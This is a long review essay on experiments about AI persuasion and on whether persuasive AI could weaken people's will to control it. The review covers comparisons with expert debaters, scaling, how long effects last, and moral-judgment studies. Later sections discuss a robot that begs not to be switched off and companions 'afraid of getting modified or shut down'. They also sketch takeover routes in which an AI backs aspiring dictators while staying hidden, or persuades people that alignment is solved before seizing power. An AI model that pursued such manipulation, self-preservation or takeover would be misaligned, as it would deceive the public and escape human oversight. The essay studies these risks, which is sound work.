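Tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments in which AI systems tried to change their minds. Most of these experiments measure opinions on public policy, so participants can change their answers without changing their values.

### The standard design

A participant first rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages for about ten minutes with an AI or a person who argues for the statement. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

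Researchers randomly assign people to the persuaded group or the control group, so the groups start out alike on average. If the persuaded group ends with an average rating of 62 and the control group with 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 12 points, or one person in five could have moved by 60 while the rest stayed where they were, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

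### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three used ten statements about British policy. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

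| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the statements they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

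Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was four points below it.

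Among people who at first opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group. These figures seem more dramatic than the averages, partly because they count someone who moves from 45 to 55 the same as someone who moves from 5 to 95.

The contest took place entirely in typed text between strangers, although canvassers usually work face to face. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AI compares with a friend, a priest or a trusted family doctor.

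### Why AI was more persuasive

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems wrote about 294 words and replied in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and those systems no longer had a lead over the coached debaters.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no further advantage for AI persuaders over human ones.

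This is good but not conclusive evidence that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so we can't isolate the claims as the cause. It is also unclear how extra claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

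The claims do not have to be true to persuade, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

If information explains most of the effect, these experiments are stronger evidence for false reassurance than for value corruption. An AI could try to win Ruth's vote, for example, by giving her more claims about hospital safety than she could check.

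### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant chose to give to the charity. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. The researchers told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

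Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave were more generous. Little money was at stake, and most people already favour helping children. The result therefore shows that AI can get people to act, but not that it can get them to act against what they care about.

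*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a study of 14,779 people, also found that AI could increase donations and signatures on real petitions. The information the AI supplied explained its effect on attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it explained the effect on behaviour. The number of claims an AI makes may therefore be a poor guide to whether it could weaken people's readiness to act, which is one of the two parts of the will to resist.

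### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is the largest study of what makes one AI more persuasive than another. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent.

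Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training after the initial stage made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in that later stage.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. From 56,283 conversations, they built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

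Dai expected this kind of training to favour attackers. However, the reward model added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, and it learned from ratings people gave right after the conversation.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for one told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to a person's moral outlook, or to draw out their own experiences as canvassers sometimes do, worked less well than the simple instruction. AI may be worse than people at these techniques, so the comparison does not show that moral appeals are weak in general, but it also does not support the idea that current chatbots persuade best by appealing to people's values.

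Personalization, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Methods included giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and training them on details such as age and party, but none added more than one point. The experiments did not test an assistant that someone has used for years, which would have far more information about that person.

The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product, since telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. A model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

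The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The estimate was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand. About 30 percent of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Single messages and larger models

An earlier experiment suggests that model size matters even less when people only read a message. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages about ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size changed opinions by 5.77 points, and the largest models did no better than human writers.

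The researchers fitted a curve in which the persuasive effect grows by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). On that curve, each doubling in size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 points, so going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion adds as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion.

The largest models may gain even less from their size than this curve suggests. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for these scores, which were already perfect for the best models, size no longer had a clear effect on persuasion. Bocconi University says, in its account of the version published in 2025, that making the largest models ten times larger might add less than one point. This estimate covers only the effect of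 size, because the researchers had not trained any of the models to persuade.

### Smaller leads and ties

How much AI outperforms people at persuasion depends on the setting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to influence the answers in a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right one or the wrong one. The quiz takers also earned money for correct answers.

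When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human did. Someone who ignored the persuader would still choose the assigned answer about half the time. For example, someone who gets 70 percent of questions right would agree with 70 percent of the honest attempts and 30 percent of the deceptive ones, which averages to 50 percent. Measured from that baseline, the AI's influence was about 17.5 points and the humans' about 10.

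When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people followed the AI 45.7 percent of the time and human persuaders 35.4 percent. The AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which the researchers link to quiz takers discovering that it was unreliable. They had many chances to discover this because the AI tried to deceive them on about half the questions. Someone like Rushing's politician, whose adviser is almost always right, would have fewer chances to catch a deception.

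Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with videos. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported it, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 and the teacher's video by 0.35. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements that lasted a minute or less.

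These ties suggest that typed conversation puts people at a disadvantage. The teacher could tell a true story in his own voice, while the debaters had to type every word. But the models in the ties were older than most of those that beat the debaters, so progress in AI may explain part of the difference.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot that argued for moderate views on American support for Ukraine reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points. But in a second experiment, chatbots did about as well as paid humans and fixed texts.

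Firm loyalties seem harder to change. In a study published in *Nature*, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in recent national elections. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States, where the contest was more divisive. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, which had 336 participants, those with moderate views also seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views dug in when a chatbot disagreed with them.

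### How long the effects last

Most of the change in political opinions fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the statements again. The effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

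| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 59–74% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | American immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy | 5–10 months | 14% |

The rows cover different people, topics and models, so they don't form a single curve. The last figure is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, an effect that is detectable after ten months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as the humans'.

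Corrections of false beliefs may last longer. Before 2026, the longest follow-up of such corrections came two months after AI conversations about conspiracy theories, and Liu and colleagues describe the reduction in belief as durable. This is possibly because a person who learns why a theory is wrong can remember the reason, while someone who hears dozens of claims about a tax may soon forget most of them. If so, the longest-lasting persuasion is not necessarily the kind that the argument about value corruption depends on.

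### Experiments on moral judgments

Only a few experiments have tried to change moral judgments. Lyu and colleagues tested chatbots that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Their second experiment had 274 American participants and a control group with no chatbot. The rule-based chatbot raised people's scores for caring about rules by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the consequence-based chatbot raised their scores for caring about consequences by 0.67.

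Participants then judged 11 new policies that neither chatbot had discussed, including compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and government surveillance. The researchers estimated that the chatbot that argued from rules made participants less willing to vote for each policy, because it made them care more about rules. Their explanation is that people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. The chatbot that argued from consequences didn't have this effect, perhaps because people disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

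This finding is relevant to AI control because strict limits on AI would also be a new policy in most countries. A chatbot could conceivably make people more reluctant to adopt such limits without mentioning AI, but this is speculation because the list did not include AI regulation. The estimate also depends on a statistical model of how the chatbot affected the votes, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups.

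In Teng and colleagues' study, chatbots argued for harsher or milder judgments of particular acts, and participants found these chatbots no more convincing and no less likeable than a neutral one. The researchers concluded that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. This may be right, but people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it. The 53 participants were mostly young adults at one university, so the size of the effect could be quite different among other people.

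### Experiments on switching machines off

Experiments in which an AI argues about its own regulation, shutdown or rights are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because the argument's fourth premise is about the will to resist AI in particular. Researchers could easily fill part of the gap with the standard design, by asking people whether governments should be able to shut down any AI system, having a chatbot argue that they shouldn't, and asking again a year later.

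The nearest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment with a small humanoid robot, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). In the experiment, 85 people spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with the robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was afraid.

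Of the 43 people whose robot pleaded not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. People who switched off a pleading robot took about ten seconds, compared with about five for a silent one.

A hidden experimenter controlled the robot's side of the conversation. The robot's plea appealed to compassion that people already had, so it did not need to change their values. Even so, 30 of the 43 people switched it off, although leaving it on would have done no harm. People might be much less lenient towards a machine that was doing harm.

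People's existing views of robots also matter. Horstmann and colleagues found that a robot's plea to stay on did not make people with very negative views of robots hesitate noticeably longer. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which people with positive views were more likely to grant such a request. If years of pleasant experience with AI make people fonder of it, these requests could become more effective without anyone arguing for them.

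### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments are paid to have the conversation, but outside a study, a persuader must get and keep people's attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they found that campaigns could reach large numbers of people much more easily with the ordinary methods. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, and expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

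People may be more willing to talk than this suggests. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. An assistant that people use every day would already have an audience.

The participants also heard only one side. In an election or a public debate about AI, opponents would answer, perhaps with AI systems of their own. A 13-point effect measured without opposing arguments could shrink to almost nothing if people also heard an equally good reply. The standard design cannot show whether rival persuaders would cancel each other out or whether the one with more access to people would win.

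Many participants did not know what their partner was trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment in which some people saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, while others also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. The label alone made no meaningful difference, but revealing the instructions made the chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. The measured effects may therefore overstate how much an AI would persuade people who know it is trying to influence them, though not people who trust it.

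The effect of a single conversation may also be a poor guide to the effect of long-term use. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) stresses that influence depends on the person and the setting, and can build up with repeated exposure. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 12 points, and 40 percent of the remaining effect survives each month. If someone repeats the conversation monthly and the effects add up, the shift approaches 12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 points just after each conversation and 8 points just before the next.

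Nobody has shown that effects add up like this. People might tire of an argument they have heard before, as they tired of the unreliable AI in the quiz, or each repetition might make the new opinion a bigger part of how they see themselves. In the example, the shift also disappears once the conversations stop, so it would depend on continued persuasion rather than be a lasting change in values. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow people for months or years and measure what they care about after the persuasion ends.

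## Whether persuasion has a ceiling far below mind control

In typed conversation, AI already changes opinions more than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. But its lead is only a few points on a 100-point scale, and most of the effect fades within a year. Some writers expect that more capable AI will be able to make people want almost anything. Others think persuasion has a low ceiling, however intelligent the persuader.

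### Levels of persuasion

Writers use "superpersuasion" for anything from a small edge over the best human persuaders to mind control, so people who disagree about whether it is possible may mean different things by it. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Have humans reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good salesperson | Win over people who are already half interested | Yes, routinely |
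| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | Yes, but rarely |
| Personal charisma at scale | Do the same to millions, with a separate approach for each | No |
| Hypnotic influence | Get most people to do some things they would normally refuse | No |
| Full control | Make anyone want or do anything | No |

Charismatic leaders usually owe a lot to their circumstances. Rasputin gained great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, but the tsarina was isolated and believed that he could heal her son. Other people at court saw through him and had him killed. Hypnotists need willing subjects and generally cannot get them to harm themselves or others.

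A 13-point shift in opinions about British policy belongs near the first level, even though AI achieves it more reliably than any person in the experiments. AI can therefore be better than every human at one kind of persuasion and still be far from able to control anyone.

Few writers argue that persuasion could amount to full mind control. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Even if such words existed, an AI would have to find them using only what it could learn about him from outside his head.

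### The evolutionary argument

In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that natural selection should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. He said that communication survives only if it benefits both sides on average, because if listening did people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop.

Humans accept far more information from others than chimpanzees do. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust others. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier says he thinks humans can safely accept more because they check what they are told, which he calls "open vigilance". People change their minds when they hear a good argument from someone they have no reason to distrust, and otherwise tend to ignore claims they disagree with. Mercier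 thinks they more often go wrong by rejecting the truth than by accepting lies. For instance, most people who believe falsehoods about vaccines have also heard the accurate version.

The interviewer objected that evolution prepared people for a different world, in which their tastes led them to healthy food, and that companies now design snacks to exploit those tastes. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 percent, despite the temptation. But a small daily excess adds up over the years, and an AI that people use every day could change their values just as gradually.

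The evolutionary argument is also about averages. Suppose 95 percent of an adviser's messages add 1 point to the listener's welfare and the other 5 percent take away 10 points. The average message then adds 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points, so evolution would favour listening even though one message in twenty does serious harm. In a *Book Review* on the website Traditions of Conflict, one reader of Mercier agreed that people are much less gullible than others assume, but doubted that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. The argument is good evidence that strangers can't easily manipulate people, but weaker evidence about a trusted source like the AI that advised Rushing's politician.

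### Campaigns and mind-control programmes

Political campaigns are among the largest organised attempts to change minds, and their record supports Mercier. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reports that spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion. Yet a review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising does little better. A company that spends 1 percent more on it typically sells about 0.1 percent more.

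Simon and Altay argue that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than familiar problems such as politicians' willingness to lie, although commentators had warned beforehand that it would cause chaos. AI can produce endless false stories, but people have limited attention and mostly get their news from a few sources they trust. The small minority who read a lot of false stories tend to seek them out because they already agree with them.

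This is strong evidence about advertisements and fake news, but weaker evidence about conversation. In a 2024 survey, only 7 percent of people said they used generative AI for political news. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can change opinions, and expect people to trust chatbots more as the technology becomes more accurate. They also saw early signs that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, since a chatbot that talked people out of false conspiracy theories did not weaken their belief in true ones. However, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans, which found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. People therefore cannot rely on AI to persuade them only of what is true.

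Governments have tried to control minds more directly, with little success. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, cites MKUltra, a secret CIA programme, but adds that the research does not seem to have been especially careful or effective. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected advances in behavioural science to make control of whole populations common, but they did not. These failures show that controlling minds is hard for human researchers, but they are weaker evidence about AI systems that can hold millions of conversations and learn from each one.

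### Whether better AI keeps becoming more persuasive

If each improvement in AI added less persuasive power than the last, that would also suggest a ceiling. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling for a single written message at about 12 points, but warned that training a model specifically to persuade could raise it.

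Two years later, in the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of 13.9 points for AI in conversation. A ceiling on one kind of persuasion may therefore not apply to another. The result does not refute the estimate for written messages, because the country, issues and format were different.

Human skill seemed to have a ceiling in that comparison too. Elite debaters did only 3.6 points better than random members of the public, and persuaders within each group differed little from one another. But AI moved listeners further by giving them more information in the same time, so the human ceiling came partly from how fast people can write and did not show how far listeners could be moved.

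Larger models alone still look unlikely to produce anything like mind control. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from 14 points to 40 would take about 16 such increases. Better training could add more, but nobody knows how much.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people's responses are partly unpredictable, which limits how persuasive anyone can be, and that skilled humans are already close to that limit. A critic replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that events had falsified the essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting, or soon would.

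That verdict seems premature for persuasion. AI has beaten trained humans at changing opinions and raising small donations, but Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction. They had already dismissed an experiment in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. The later experiment with a £1 bonus is an even weaker test. A better test would ask people to do something clearly bad for them that they have already refused to do.

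### Why the best humans may be only a lower bound

Barnes argued that AI might become at least as persuasive as the most charismatic humans are when they have plenty of time with a person and know a lot about them. Human persuaders rarely have that much time. A campaign can send someone to talk to a voter for twenty minutes, but it can't give every voter a companion for ten years. Barnes thought AI might be better compared to an opinionated and charismatic spouse. If so, an AI no more skilled than a human could have more influence than any campaign in history.

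AI can also practise far more than a person can. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of conversation at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute chats. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used to train its reward model. Barnes noted that developers could learn which effects last by sending follow-up surveys or tracking how users behave over time.

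Another argument is that an AI could win over more people than any one human persuader, because different people fall for different persuaders. Suppose ten very persuasive people can each independently win over a random tenth of the public. An AI that could imitate all ten would win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But if the same suggestible people respond to every persuader, it would win over little more than 10 percent. Personalization has added little in experiments so far, which counts against the higher figure, although those experiments were short.

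Imitation may also fail because the effect of words depends on who says them. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as talk. The same threat means something different coming from a large, frightening man than from a child or a chatbot.

People disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. Sceptics often think of it as ordinary talk that somehow makes a person agree. Others include bribery, blackmail and deception, which can already get people to do things they had decided against. In one informal experiment, the creator of a play-money betting market promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and invited users to change the creator's mind. The creator would have estimated the chance of holding out at about 80 percent, but settled on "yes" after a month of appeals and about $4,000 in donations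 to charity. A critic replied that this showed only that the creator's price was low.

AI could get people to do more if it also used bribery, blackmail and deception, but these methods would add much less to its ability to change what people value. Bribery and blackmail mainly make people acquiesce, and deception can falsely reassure them. An official who takes a bribe to keep a dangerous system running may still wish that someone would shut it down.

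### Barnes's forecast and the situation in 2026

In 2021 Barnes estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans.

Barnes estimated the chances of three kinds of persuasive AI, but called the numbers "very made-up". The most powerful kind, given a 15 percent chance, would talk to people who had been told that it might lie to them, and about half would come away trusting it more than any other source, at least for a few days. Barnes gave a 30 percent chance to a companion that about half of people bonded with over some months, and that influenced their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would. An assistant that about half of people relied on more than their friends for answers they could not check also got 30 percent.

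By late 2026, AI had the conversational ability that all three required. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and AI out-argues champion debaters in text. The assistant seems closest to what Barnes described, because many people already ask AI for advice on questions they cannot check themselves. But the persuasion experiments did not measure whether half of users trust it more than their friends. They also provide no evidence for the most powerful kind, since moving an opinion about tax policy by 13 points is very different from becoming someone's most trusted source after a warning. Nobody can fully score the forecast yet, partly because it depends on how far these systems precede AI that can plan strategically.

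### Whether slight superiority is enough

An AI may not need anything close to mind control to take over a country. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate between its author and a friend. The friend compared power to an efficient market, where nobody keeps an easy advantage for long because others notice and respond, and argued that a society pushes back in a way that a hacked computer doesn't. The author answered that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, so an AI could do the same by helping people like them.

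The AI could help many ambitious people and then concentrate on those who made progress, so it would not have to choose the right person at the start. If it backed 200 people and each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87 percent.

However, a failed attempt can expose the whole campaign. Suppose the AI backs one person at a time, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 2 percent chance of exposing the AI and ending the campaign. The AI has at most a one in three chance of succeeding before being exposed, no matter how many people it tries. Secrecy may matter as much as persuasive skill, and the friend's point about societies pushing back is strongest here.

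The historical examples are also a biased sample, because most would-be dictators failed. The author accepted this but doubted that the successes were all luck, since Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. The author thought an AI could also wait for a crisis, or help to cause one.

A reader imagined a less dramatic route, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI brings together five capable people with different skills. They trust one another because they all trust the AI, and they work to win over a politician or discredit the AI's critics. However, the same reader had the impression that the young engineers and security experts such a plan would need are surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI. If so, the people who are easiest to persuade may not be the most useful to the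 plan.

Another reader asked what an AI would do with its new influence if it still needed humans to run the economy. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, speed up the building of robots that could replace people, and only then take over. If everyone had an equally persuasive AI, more people might compete for power and nobody might gain much of it. But a small group that owned the best systems could use them to concentrate power.

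These replies do not refute the claim that slight superiority is enough for some targets, such as the head of a company who already wants to give its AI more authority. An AI would not need to change such a person's values, because it could encourage hopes they already have. The claim therefore gives much more reason to think that humans could lose control through a few well-placed people than that a whole population could stop wanting to resist.

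### One conversation and years of influence

Much of the evidence for a low ceiling comes from brief exposure. The 754 political ads would total just over six hours if each ran 30 seconds. Someone who talks to an AI for an hour a day spends more time than that with it in a week, and the AI can answer their objections.

Barnes pointed out that each conversation only has to make people trust the AI enough to come back before the effect wears off. So even if one conversation can change people only a little, the AI could still influence them greatly over many years.

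Mercier, who expects AI to end up not much more persuasive than the most charismatic humans, agrees that people can change a great deal over long periods. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of gay marriage, which has gained support in most Western countries over the past 40 years. Much of the change came from younger generations, but many individuals changed their minds too. Mercier thinks this happens when everyone discusses an issue for years and hears arguments from family, friends and colleagues. He found it hard to imagine anyone producing such conversations on a large scale, partly because the public can pay attention to only a few issues at a time.

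An AI that people treated as a friend could supply those conversations, so Mercier's example weakens the case for a low ceiling on what years of influence can do. But many people argued about gay marriage and nobody controlled the result, so the example does not show that one persuader could decide where opinion ends up. Repetition can also backfire. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

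If effects in the usual experiments stopped growing, that alone would not prove that persuasion has a ceiling, because the scales limit how much change can be recorded. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low but 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. A better test would measure something with more room for change, such as how much of their own money people will give to a cause they had firmly refused to support.

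Researchers could look for a limit on how much one conversation can persuade people by comparing several generations of models, each trained on ten times as many persuasive conversations as the one before. If the effects levelled off while most people still refused to be persuaded, that would be good evidence of a limit. Researchers would also have to vary the amount of contact to look for a limit on years of influence. They could randomly assign people to 1, 10 or 100 hours with a persuasive AI over a year, give others the same amounts of time with a neutral one, and measure everyone's values long after the contact ended.

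Researchers would need to tell participants what the AI was trying to do, and the warning would probably make them harder to persuade. Even so, if 100 hours of contact changed people no more than 10 hours did, and stronger models did no better than weaker ones, that would be good evidence that persuasion stops well short of mind control. If the effect kept growing with each extra hour, any ceiling would have to be higher than the effect reached after 100 hours.

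## Trust, attachment and dependence built over months

A person who uses an AI every day can change a great deal even if no single conversation persuades them. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for train times, recipes and help with her tax return. She soon finds out whether the answers were right, and nearly all of them are. Later she asks it whether to forgive her brother and how to vote. Five hundred good answers about trains and tax are weak evidence of how well it handles these questions, but they are the only evidence she has, so she trusts it here too.

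Over time her judgment may weaken because she seldom practises making such decisions. She may also still decide for herself, but by standards she has picked up from the assistant. Neither change is necessarily bad, since people with a reliable adviser often decide better, and neither is necessarily value corruption.

### Barnes's companion and assistant

Two of the three systems in Barnes's 2021 forecast, the companion and the assistant, would work slowly like this. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over weeks or longer. In Barnes's version, someone else fully controls the opinions it conveys. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a pessimistic scenario in which 30 percent of young single people talk to a companion regularly within five years. The companions are free because marketers pay to have them promote products. Five years later,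 companies that face unwelcome regulation use the companions to win public sympathy. Users feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down".

That campaign would be a direct attempt to weaken people's will to resist AI. It would appeal to compassion they already had, as did the robot that begged people not to switch it off.

Users of an AI assistant come to trust it on questions they can't check. They also let it summarize the news, so it selects which stories they hear about. It also becomes hard for them to switch to another product.

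In Barnes's central scenario, developers improve the assistant using customer feedback, and nobody needs to steer it. Users give the best ratings to strong arguments for what they already think and weak versions of opposing arguments. This would strengthen people's existing values more than it changed them. For example, someone who wanted strict limits on AI would hear good reasons for them every day. The assistant therefore threatens people's will to resist AI mainly if its owner steers it or if its users were never worried about AI.

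Barnes expected these products to take years to spread, and thought they would matter only if AI developed fairly slowly. In the optimistic scenario, perhaps 5 percent of people use romantic chatbots and are embarrassed about it. Use has since spread further than that, at least for emotional support in general. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and that 4 percent did so daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, so the same product often serves as both companion and assistant.

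### How a relationship can change what people want

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a long relationship, an AI helps form the goals by which its user will later judge it. The paper therefore rejects, for such relationships, developers' usual assumption that people's goals exist before they meet an AI and stay the same while it learns them.

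In the psychology of human relationships, three features are relevant here: each partner's behaviour affects the other, neither partner can be replaced without changing the relationship, and past interactions shape later ones. A chatbot that forgets every conversation and treats everyone alike largely lacks these features. Memory and personalization make it seem more like a partner, and an AI that also carries out tasks gives its user practical reasons to stay.

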